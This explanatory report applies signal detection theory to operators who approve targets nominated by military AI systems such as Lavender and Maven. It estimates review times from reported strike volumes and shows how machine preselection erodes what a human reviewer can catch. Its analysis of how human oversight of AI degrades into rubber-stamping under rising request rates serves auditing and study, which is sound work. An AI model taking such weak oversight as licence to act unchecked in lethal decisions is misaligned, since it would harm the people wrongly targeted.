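# Signal detection analysis of human approval of machine-nominated targets as request rates rise

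## The approval decision and how signal detection theory measures it

Signal detection theory is a statistical method for studying decisions people make on uncertain evidence. It separately measures how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart and how ready that person is to say yes, which a simple count of errors mixes together. Psychologists have applied it to radiologists reading X-rays, jurors weighing guilt and inspectors on production lines. It also fits the more recent task of approving or rejecting military targets proposed by software.

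Software can propose targets faster than people used to find them. As the request rate (the number of proposals that reach one operator per hour) rises, the operator has less time for each proposal. A common worry is that operators then start to approve by default, meaning that they approve unless something stands out against a proposal, sometimes without reading it. A rising share of approvals is weak evidence of this because it has several possible causes. The software may have improved, so that more of its proposals deserve approval. The operator may have become worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, or may still tell them apart as well as before but require less evidence to approve. Signal detection theory can help distinguish these explanations, provided that someone can establish afterwards which proposals were sound.

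### The task and its four outcomes

The software searches sensor data, records or other intelligence for persons and objects that fit a description, and sends each match to the operator as a nomination. The operator looks at the evidence on the display, such as imagery, a location or a confidence score, and then approves or rejects the nomination. A nomination is valid if the software has identified the person or object correctly and that person or object is a lawful target, and invalid otherwise. The nomination of a soldier who has surrendered is therefore invalid even if the software identified the soldier correctly.

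Throughout, the signal is a valid target and "yes" means approval. Two states of the world and two responses give four outcomes, with the theory's standard names in brackets:

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid nomination** | Correct approval (hit) | Wrongful rejection (miss) |
| **Invalid nomination** | Wrongful approval (false alarm) | Correct rejection |

The correct approval rate, H, is the share of valid nominations that the operator approves. The wrongful approval rate, F, is the share of invalid nominations that the operator approves. H and F determine the whole table, because the other two cells are 1 − H and 1 − F. Each rate has its own denominator, so an operator who approves 16 of 100 invalid nominations has an F of 0.16 whether the queue also holds 9 valid nominations or 900.

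McClelland's (2011) *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter that recommends the method to intelligence agencies, illustrates the two errors with a pair of naval disasters. The miss occurred in May 1987, when the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi fighter but did not judge it hostile, and its two missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 civilians aboard, a false alarm that corresponds to a wrongful approval. McClelland suggests that the attack on the Stark probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk firing wrongly. This is plausible, but one incident cannot establish it, because a crew with an unchanged standard and poor information would sometimes make the same mistake. McClelland also warns against judging performance by a few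 spectacular events. To distinguish a changed standard from poor discrimination, an analyst needs many decisions on both valid and invalid cases, and a way to score them.

### Sensitivity, criterion and the overlap of evidence

The operator forms an impression of how strongly the evidence supports each nomination. Signal detection theory treats that impression as a single number, the decision variable, which only the operator experiences. Valid nominations produce higher values on average, but the valid and invalid distributions overlap. A real missile launcher under netting may look unconvincing, and a crane lorry photographed from a bad angle may look like a launcher. The operator adopts a cut-off and approves every nomination whose value exceeds it. H is the proportion of the valid distribution above the cut-off, and F is the proportion of the invalid distribution above it.

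Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through one such pair of curves. The noise curve (invalid nominations, in this report) has a mean of 0, the signal curve (valid nominations) has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, 93.32% of the signal curve and 30.85% of the noise curve lie above it, so H is 0.93 and F is 0.31. A lower cut-off raises both rates and a higher one reduces both. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

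An analyst uses z-scores to work back from the two observed rates to the curves. The z-score of a proportion is the point on a normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, below which that proportion of the area lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function is NORM.S.INV in spreadsheets and qnorm in the statistical language R.

Now put the mean of the invalid curve at 0, the mean of the valid curve at d′ and the cut-off at k. It follows that z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off and leaves sensitivity:

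d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the operator cannot tell valid from invalid nominations, and there is no upper limit. d′ does not depend on k, so it stays the same however lenient or strict the operator is.

The curves cross halfway between the means, at d′/2, and at that neutral point the evidence favours neither answer. The criterion, c, is the distance from the neutral point to the cut-off, k − d′/2. In terms of the observed rates:

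c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Negative values of c indicate a lean towards approval, and positive values a lean towards rejection. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, z(H) is 1.5 and z(F) is −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses the same formulas for d′ and c in an experiment on AI recommendations. It is easy to drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which makes a lenient operator look strict. A c of 0 means the operator leans neither way, but it is not necessarily the best value, which depends on how serious each type of error is and on the proportion of nominations that are valid.

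The formulas also run backwards. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

An operator's sensitivity and criterion are enough to predict their hit rate and false-alarm rate. Those rates can then be used to predict the number of errors in a queue if the numbers of valid and invalid targets in it are known.

Older work often measures leniency with the likelihood ratio β. At any value of the decision variable, the height of the valid curve divided by the height of the invalid curve shows how many times more likely that value is for a valid target than for an invalid one. β is this ratio at the cut-off. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example the heights are 0.1295 and 0.3521, so β is 0.37, and the operator approves whenever the ratio exceeds 0.37. A β of 1 means no bias either way, and lower values mean a bias towards approval.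 *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses β in this way to model a person who receives advice from an automatic classifier, with separate sensitivities for the person and the classifier.

The two measures of leniency, β and c, are related by the equation ln β = c × d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. An operator with a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5 therefore has the same β, 0.37, as an operator with a d′ of 1 and a c of −1. An auditor who tracked only β would miss that the second operator's cut-off is twice as far from the neutral point. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now recommend c for this reason, since changes in sensitivity do not affect it. β is still useful for calculating the best standard, because costs and prior odds translate directly into a likelihood ratio.

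The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F for every possible cut-off at a fixed sensitivity. As an operator with a d′ of 2 becomes more lenient, they move along the curve, for example from an F of 0.16 and an H of 0.84 to 0.31 and 0.93, and then to 0.50 and 0.98. The diagonal, where H equals F, represents guessing, and greater sensitivity moves the curve further from it, towards the upper left corner. McClelland points out that every position on a given curve reflects the same skill, and that the positions differ in how much the person fears each kind of error. The area under the curve measures skill, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the probability that an operator who saw one valid and one invalid nomination side by side would pick the valid one. When the equal-variance model holds, the area is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.92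 for a d′ of 2 and 0.76 for a d′ of 1.

### A thousand nominations

As an invented example, suppose that software sends 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are valid and 100 are invalid. The prior validity, p, is the share of nominations that are valid before the operator reviews them, which here is 0.9. Operator A has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and Operator B has a d′ of 1 and a c of −1.

For Operator A, H is Φ(1), or 0.84, and F is Φ(−1), or 0.16. Operator A approves 757 of the 900 valid nominations and 16 of the 100 invalid ones. For Operator B, H is Φ(1.5), or 0.93, and F is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Operator B approves 840 valid nominations and 69 invalid ones. The table adds a rule that approves everything and two intermediate cases, each of which changes one quantity and holds the other constant.

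| | d′ | c | Valid approved | Invalid approved | Overall accuracy | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 2 | 0 | 757 | 16 | 84% | 77% |
| Lower criterion only | 2 | −1 | 880 | 50 | 93% | 93% |
| Lower sensitivity only | 1 | 0 | 622 | 31 | 69% | 65% |
| Operator B | 1 | −1 | 840 | 69 | 87% | 91% |
| Approve everything | – | – | 900 | 100 | 90% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 decisions that are correct. It rises from 84% for Operator A to 87% for Operator B, even though wrongful approvals more than quadruple. Operator B gets 83 more valid nominations right and 53 more invalid ones wrong, a net gain of 30 correct decisions. Accuracy counts every decision equally, and valid nominations are nine times as common as invalid ones, so a small improvement in accuracy on valid nominations outweighs a much larger decline on invalid ones. For the same reason,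 approving every nomination would be more accurate than either operator. Among the targets each operator approves, the invalid share rises from 2% to nearly 8%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of nominations, since it equals pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), where p is the share of nominations that are valid, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If half the nominations were valid, Operator A would score 84% and Operator B 62%. Operator B scores higher once more than about 85% are valid. A commander who compared two units, or the same unit before and after a software update, could therefore mistake a change in the mix of nominations for an improvement in human performance.

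The agreement rate, the share of nominations on which the operator agrees with the machine, is no better a measure. It is 77% for Operator A and 91% for Operator B, and an observer could read the difference as either well-placed trust in good software or rubber-stamping. Benk and Miller criticize research on decision aids more generally because evaluations of accuracy and agreement do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require. Even H − F, a popular correction that subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate, falls from 0.68 to 0.48 when only the criterion moves, from 0 to −1, at a d′ of 2. Stanislaw and Todorov list it among the measures that confound sensitivity and leniency.

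The intermediate rows show the effect of each fault separately. A drop in the criterion raises wrongful approvals from 16 to 50 but makes accuracy look excellent. A loss of sensitivity raises them only to 31 but makes accuracy look poor. An organisation that watched only accuracy would therefore be alarmed by the loss of sensitivity, even though it lets through fewer invalid targets than the drop in the criterion.

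### What the measures assume

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Researchers cannot test either condition from yes/no decisions alone, and the equality of the standard deviations is the more doubtful. If the standard deviations differ, an operator who only becomes more lenient will appear to gain or lose sensitivity. Researchers usually respond by collecting confidence ratings as well as approvals, because each boundary between ratings gives one point on the ROC curve and the points together show its shape. Some researchers instead use A′, which does not require normal distributions, though Stanislaw and Todorov generally prefer the ROC area estimated from ratings.

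The calculation also assumes that the operator keeps the same cut-off across all the pooled decisions. If, in another invented example, an operator has a d′ of 2 all day but works at a c of 0 in the morning and −1 in the afternoon, with the same mix of nominations in each half, the pooled hit and false-alarm rates are 0.91 and 0.33, which give a d′ of 1.78. The drop comes entirely from the averaging, since the operator's ability to discriminate has not changed. Scoring in shorter blocks reduces this error but leaves fewer invalid nominations in each block.

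Approval by default raises a harder problem, because d′ and c are calculated on the assumption that the operator weighs the evidence every time. An operator who approves 63% of nominations unread and judges the other 37% exactly as Operator A would has an H of 0.94 and an F of 0.69. These give a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −1.03, almost the values of Operator B, who reads every nomination and discriminates poorly. The two operators need quite different help, but H and F are too similar to distinguish them. Records of review time, or of what the operator opened before approving, might distinguish them. It is therefore safer to treat d′ and c as descriptions of a pattern of decisions, and to consider other evidence before calling a low d′ a failure of perception.

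For some approval patterns, d′ and c cannot be calculated without a statistical correction. An operator who approves everything, for example, has an H and an F of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Calculating H and F also requires ground truth, a reliable later finding about which nominations were valid. Researchers can build this into a laboratory experiment, but combat records seldom contain it.

### From radar to the oversight of AI

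The theory grew out of military radar, where an operator had to decide whether a trace on a noisy screen was an aircraft. In the 1950s the Electronic Defense Group, a University of Michigan laboratory, developed a general theory from this problem. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner brought the ideas into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. According to McClelland, the US Army Signal Corps funded the research behind the founding psychological paper, by Tanner and John Swets in 1954. David Green joined them as a student and, in *A homily on signal detection theory* (2020), recalls the work as a new way of thinking about the sensitivity of sensory systems. Green and Swets set out the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), which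 remains the standard reference.

Signal detection theory spread beyond the laboratory because of disagreements that error counts could not explain. In 1949 the president of a radiologists' society reported that different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, which disturbed the profession. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, part of the reason was that some radiologists were more lenient, needing less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. They also describe jury research, which is closer to target approval. Instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. If target approval works the same way, a new order about the standard of proof would move c and leave d′ unchanged.

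*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024, *Minds and Machines*) applies signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. Laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight that reliably reduces risk, and Langer and colleagues argue that this depends on detecting errors reliably. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well an overseer detects errors in a system's output, from response bias, which is the overseer's tendency to report an error given the evidence perceived. They group the influences on both into features of the task, the system and the person. The paper is conceptual and offers a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses. Experiments such as Benk and Miller's have since begun to measure sensitivity and response bias directly.

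The paper covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Someone must choose a standard of fairness before the detection of unfairness can be scored, and the same difficulty arises in targeting. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system selects women at a rate of 0.30 and men at 0.40. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may breach the provider's standard, but the person overseeing the system may have discretion to judge the result fair. With ten candidates of each sex, the difference is one person. Accepting the output counts as either a missed error or a correct decision, depending on the standard used.

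Whether a vehicle is a missile launcher is a question of fact, but whether it is a valid target, meaning a lawful object of attack, also depends on a legal standard and on how a reviewer applies it. Two reviewers who read the law differently could compute different values of H, F, d′ and c from the same approvals. Auditors have to set the standard before they score the operator, or the operator's apparent sensitivity will partly reflect disagreement about the law.

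*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, and its three preconditions for success help explain why sensitivity might be low. The relevant information must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. For an operator reviewing nominations, the first precondition fails if the display omits the fact that would have shown the target to be invalid. The second fails if the fact is on the screen but the operator has too little time to notice it. Either failure lowers d′, and the operator cannot restore the lost discrimination by being more cautious.

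The third precondition affects both measures. Gaube and colleagues say that interpretation is influenced by experience, which should affect d′, and by the perceived costs of errors and interventions, which affect c. They also set conditions for acting on a judgement, including authority and willingness to intervene. An operator may recognise an invalid target and approve it anyway because a rejection would need a superior's agreement. The approval will be recorded as wrongful and counted against the operator's sensitivity or criterion, although the cause lies in the chain of command. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, so its fit to targeting is an inference.

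### Studies that code the error as the signal

Langer and colleagues treat the machine's error as the signal, so "yes" means reporting an error. Studies of attention do the same, because they test whether a person watching a long run of ordinary events will catch the rare one that matters. When nine nominations in ten are valid, the rare event is the invalid nomination, so a hit in such a study is a correct rejection in the table of outcomes above. Usage varies even within one paper. Stanislaw and Todorov treat desirable applicants as the signal in personnel selection, but unacceptable items as the signal in industrial inspection.

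The conversion is exact. Under the reverse coding, the hit rate is 1 − F and the false alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − x) = −z(x), d′ stays the same, c changes sign and β becomes 1/β. Operator B has a d′ of 1 and a c of −1 as an approver. As a detector of errors, the same operator has a hit rate of 0.31, a false alarm rate of 0.07, a d′ of 1 and a c of +1.

Researchers call a person who says yes readily "liberal" and one who says yes reluctantly "conservative", but which is safer depends on what yes means. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, which concerns software that checks dispensed pills, counts a correctly flagged error as a hit and describes a more liberal system as safer because it flags more possible mistakes. In target approval, yes means approving the target, so a liberal operator lets more invalid nominations through. When watchers in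 an attention study become more conservative and their hit rate falls, the equivalent result for an approver is therefore a lower c and a higher F.

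## Request rates and review times reported from current operations

A test of how operators handle rising request rates should ideally use rates similar to those they face in practice. Neither the Israeli nor the US military appears to have published how many nominations reach one operator per hour, or how long operators spend on each. The public record consists of strike totals from officials, claims about what the software can handle, and accounts from a few people who worked with it.

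These sources use "target" for anything that the software picks out of the data, that it nominates, that an operator approves or that forces strike. Much of what the software picks out may never reach an operator, and forces also strike targets that people found without the software. The request rate depends on the number of targets nominated, which sources report less often than the number struck.

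### The dispute over Lavender

The most widely quoted review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, with little human oversight. At its peak the system had marked 37,000 people, according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University blog. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such tools, according to Common Dreams. The magazine had earlier described the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures rather than people.

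In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described personally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male. At that pace, an officer working without a break would review 180 nominations an hour and all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habits, and no published log supports it. According to The Conversation, another Israeli intelligence officer had said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". This suggests a heavy load but does not give a review time. Dawn noted that the US government had not verified the +972 report when its spokesman John Kirby discussed it on CNN.

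+972 also reported that Lavender misidentified people about 10% of the time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, repeats the magazine's claim that the army considered this error rate tolerable. If the figure holds for the nominations that reached operators, prior validity was at most 0.9, and possibly lower, because correctly identifying a person does not by itself make them a valid target. The 10% describes the software's output before human review, so an analyst cannot use it as a wrongful approval rate.

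The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, compares this denial with the press reports. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It said neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. These statements describe what the rules require but give no review times, so they do not settle whether some officers spent only 20 seconds on a required check.

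Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, reports a different range: vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. The shortest of these times is nine times as long as 20 seconds. She also reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. Her investigation for the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald republished, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people.

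Some of Dwoskin's sources nevertheless support parts of the +972 account. Two said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without corroborating the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Three people said Lavender scored each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's reply to the Guardian.

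Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) accept the longer review times in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of automation bias among West Point cadets. They write in a footnote that the initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite Dwoskin's article. Its range of three minutes to five hours is evidence against 20 seconds as the general practice, but its testimony about missing corroboration makes "likely incorrect" too strong. Review times may have varied between units and over the course of the war, and the officer's 20 seconds may have been a final check after longer work by analysts.

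Kahn and colleagues prefer the explanation that commanders accepted lower scores from Lavender, which would also matter to an auditor. Accepting lower scores would let more weak nominations into the queue, so prior validity would fall and wrongful approvals would rise, even if every operator kept the same sensitivity and criterion.

The strike rate alone does not imply 20-second reviews. Dwoskin reports that on 2 November 2023 the IDF credited the Gospel with helping it bomb 12,000 targets, which is about 450 a day since 7 October. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any time, they had more than five hours of combined working time for each target struck. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian, calculated a peak of roughly two strikes a minute, which would still have left the 100 soldiers 50 minutes of combined working time per target. The actual time was probably much shorter, because some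 of the 300 may have had other jobs and the centre also had to vet nominations that did not lead to strikes.

Dwoskin also gives one of the few figures for targets produced rather than struck. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts could once produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine generated 100 a day. That is only about four an hour for the whole organisation. But Kohavi was describing the years before the war, and Dwoskin writes that the Gospel could quickly produce hundreds more targets once the existing list ran low.

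### Maven in the war with Iran

Newer figures come mainly from the United States, which has used the Maven Smart System in its war with Iran since 28 February 2026. Maven is a government-owned platform that Palantir develops. It combines satellite imagery, drone video, intelligence reports and other data on one map, and computer-vision software marks potential targets.

The highest reported daily volume, 5,000 targets, comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the fivefold gain in targeting speed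 to an anonymous official quoted in Manson's book. The 5,000 is therefore best read as an unnamed official's estimate of capacity. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the language models speed up the steps towards a decision and do not find the targets. A fivefold gain in processing therefore need not mean five times as many nominations.

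*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, restates the estimate as an ability to "identify and hit 5,000 targets per day". The strike totals are far lower. Manson reported US Central Command's figures as 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days. In September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. This averages 342 a day, which is consistent with the CSIS estimate, cited by Newsmax, that the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

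Daily rates for shorter periods are less reliable because officials give round or minimum figures. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports an official figure of more than 2,000 targets identified with Maven and bombed in the first 96 hours. If this figure and Manson's numbers were exact, the pace would have fallen to about 330 a day after the first day and then doubled.

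It is also unclear how many of these targets the software nominated. In the spring, Manson told Tech Policy Press that Central Command had confirmed using a variety of AI tools but had not named Maven. Officials have since credited Maven by name without giving its share of the nominations. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that the first thousand strikes were "not exclusively down to AI", and some of the targets may have come from lists planners drew up before the war. The totals also do not show how many targets were valid. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) raises that question about a school in Minab, and Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) raises it about earlier strikes in Somalia.

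The 342 strikes equal about 7% of the 5,000 processed targets, but this percentage is not an approval rate and does not show that operators applied a strict standard. The other 93% might include duplicates, objects that no operator ever saw, and approved targets that no aircraft was free to attack. The 5,000 may also be a capacity that the system never reached in practice.

Manson describes an American army artillery targeter who had been sceptical of Maven but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them. This sounds like approval by default, but he would have clicked the same way if he had checked each item and found nearly all of them valid. GZERO Media does not report how long he took or how many he rejected. According to CSIS, Maven's users also validate the labels that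 its software puts on objects, so some of those clicks may have confirmed a label without authorising anything.

Members of Congress heard about the problem of speed on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure such control. The five witnesses on the notice came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none came from the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold the data on staffing and review times.

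### From volume to review time

To turn a daily volume into a review time, an analyst needs the number of operators on duty. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if N nominations arrive per day and m operators share them equally, then:

review time in minutes = 1,440 × m / N

At 5,000 nominations a day, 208 arrive each hour. With 20 operators on duty, each receives about 10 an hour and has 5.8 minutes to review each one. With two on duty, each receives 104 an hour and has 35 seconds to review each one.

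The table applies the formula to several reported volumes, using invented numbers of operators. It assumes that every target in each volume reached an operator, which is unlikely for the figures for processed targets.

| Volume | 2 operators on duty | 10 operators | 20 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 a day (middle of the CSIS range for strikes) | 7.2 minutes | 36 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1,000 a day (processed, before language models) | 2.9 minutes | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
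| 5,000 a day (processed, with language models) | 35 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour (military aspiration) | 7 seconds | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |

The last row comes from NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026), which describes the mantra "a thousand decisions", a goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. Nobody has reported operators approving strikes at that rate. Even without this row, the times range from 35 seconds to 72 minutes, depending on which kind of target the analyst counts and how many operators share the work.

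These times are also upper limits for the average review. They halve if operators spend half their shift on other work, and halve again if two people must review every nomination. Operators also have less time per review when nominations arrive in bursts. If half of a day's 5,000 nominations arrived within four hours, 20 operators would have 1.9 minutes for each of them instead of 5.8.

CSIS quotes an assessment that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Those 20 people made up the whole cell. If they had worked in two shifts, only about ten would have been on duty at a time, and perhaps only some of those would have approved nominations. Wartime cells may be larger.

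Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast that planning for about 1,000 targets in 2003 took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Someone working 12 hours a day would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar's company sells the system, and he was describing planning work, so his claim is weak evidence about approval times.

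Counts of Maven's users do not help either. Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000. Many of these people probably never approve a target. According to Terrill, the Marine Corps, for instance, also uses a Maven application to file situation reports.

The formula can also be used to check whether a claimed review time is feasible. To spend 20 seconds on each of 5,000 daily nominations, a unit would need an average of 1.2 operators on duty around the clock. At three minutes each, the bottom of Dwoskin's range, it would need 10.4, and at five hours each, more than 1,000. A unit that reported 5,000 nominations a day and hours of scrutiny for each would therefore have to show that it had a very large staff.

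Figures are missing for both countries on how many people approve nominations, how many are on duty at once, how much of their shift they spend on reviews, how many of them must approve each target and how many nominations they reject. In Israel, even internal reports might not have shown how many nominations came from machines. Former officials told Dwoskin that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from those by human analysts.

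Given these gaps, a test at a single "realistic" load would be hard to defend. A reasonable set of loads would include 10 nominations per operator per hour (about six minutes each), 20 (three minutes), 104 (35 seconds) and 180 (20 seconds). Adding a condition of two an hour would show how well the same operators perform with half an hour for each nomination.

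## What the operator can add after the machine has already selected

The software determines which objects reach the screen before the operator reviews them, whether the operator has six minutes for a nomination or 20 seconds. That selection fixes the share of nominations that are valid and how closely the invalid ones resemble real targets. An operator with good judgement can therefore face a queue in which most nominations are wrong, or one in which the wrong ones are very hard to detect.

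### Prior validity depends on where the software looks

The software and the operator act as two detectors in series. The software scans every object in an area, and the operator judges only the objects it nominates.

Let the base rate, b, be the share of scanned objects that are valid targets. Hₘ is the share of those targets that the software nominates, and Fₘ is the share of all other objects that it nominates. Prior validity then follows from these three rates:

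p = bHₘ / [bHₘ + (1 − b)Fₘ]

Suppose Hₘ is 91% and Fₘ is 5%. These invented rates correspond to a machine with a d′ of 3. The table applies them to 100,000 scanned objects.

| Share of objects that are targets | Valid nominations | Invalid nominations | Prior validity (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,100 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 2% | 1,820 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 1% | 910 | 4,950 | 16% |

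The software is identical in every row. A nomination multiplies the odds that an object is a target by about 18 (0.91 divided by 0.05), but if the odds start at 1 to 99, the object is still probably not a target. An operator with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 would approve 766 valid and 785 invalid nominations from the last row, so about half of the approvals would be invalid. In the first row, only 1% of the same operator's approvals would be invalid.

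The base rate can fall during a campaign because forces destroy the obvious launchers and depots early, while the lorries and barns that resemble them remain. If targets fall from 10% of scanned objects to 2%, prior validity falls from 67% to 27%, even though the software is unchanged and its test results are as accurate as before. Prior validity would probably fall further, because the surviving targets are likely to be better hidden, which would also lower Hₘ. An operator who learned in the first week that most nominations were sound would be relying on experience that no longer applied.

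A commander who lowers the software's cut-off to get more nominations reduces prior validity further. If the machine in the example nominated 20% of non-targets instead of 5%, it would find 98% of targets instead of 91%, but prior validity at a base rate of 1% would drop from 16% to 5%. Similarly, the 10% error rate that +972 reported for Lavender would apply only at the same cut-off and in a population with the same share of militants as the one in which the army measured it.

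### Invalid nominations are the hard cases

The calculation for that operator assumed a d′ of 2 on the nominated objects, which is probably too high. Invalid nominations are the non-targets that the machine classified as targets. If the operator judges them from the same imagery, many will look like targets to the operator too.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the normal curves, again with invented values. Suppose the machine's evidence has a mean of 0 for non-targets and 3 for targets, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A cut-off of 1.645 lets through 5% of non-targets. Their average evidence is the height of the non-target curve at the cut-off divided by the area under the curve to the right of it, 0.103/0.05, or 2.06. Most targets pass the cut-off, so selection raises their average only from 3 to 3.17.

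Suppose that before selection the operator's evidence averages 0 for non-targets and 2 for targets, and that within each group it correlates with the machine's evidence at 0.5. Selection then moves the operator's averages half as far as the machine's, to 1.03 for non-targets and 2.09 for targets, a separation of 1.06. Selection also narrows the spread slightly, and dividing by the narrower spread gives 1.14. An operator with a d′ of 2 on unselected objects therefore has a d′ of only about 1.1 on nominated ones. The separation between the averages would be about 1.5 with a correlation of 0.25, and about 0.6 with a correlation of 0.75.

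The measured criterion also moves. Suppose the operator keeps the cut-off that was neutral for unselected objects, halfway between the original means. On nominated objects, that cut-off gives an H of 0.87 and an F of 0.51, and an auditor would calculate a d′ of 1.1 and a c of −0.58 from these rates. The operator would seem less perceptive and more lenient than in a test on unselected objects, despite not having changed. In the queue with a base rate of 1%, about three-quarters of this operator's approvals would be invalid.

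An organisation should measure an operator's sensitivity using errors that its own software has made. A test that mixes real targets with randomly chosen barns and lorries will overstate the operator's sensitivity on the job. Scores from before and after a software update are not directly comparable, because the new version may make different mistakes.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how shared evidence affects people. Participants watched for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. The information they monitored was independent of the alarm's, partly independent of it or dependent on it. The sensitivity of the pair fell as dependence grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the more dependent conditions were probably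 closer to real life.

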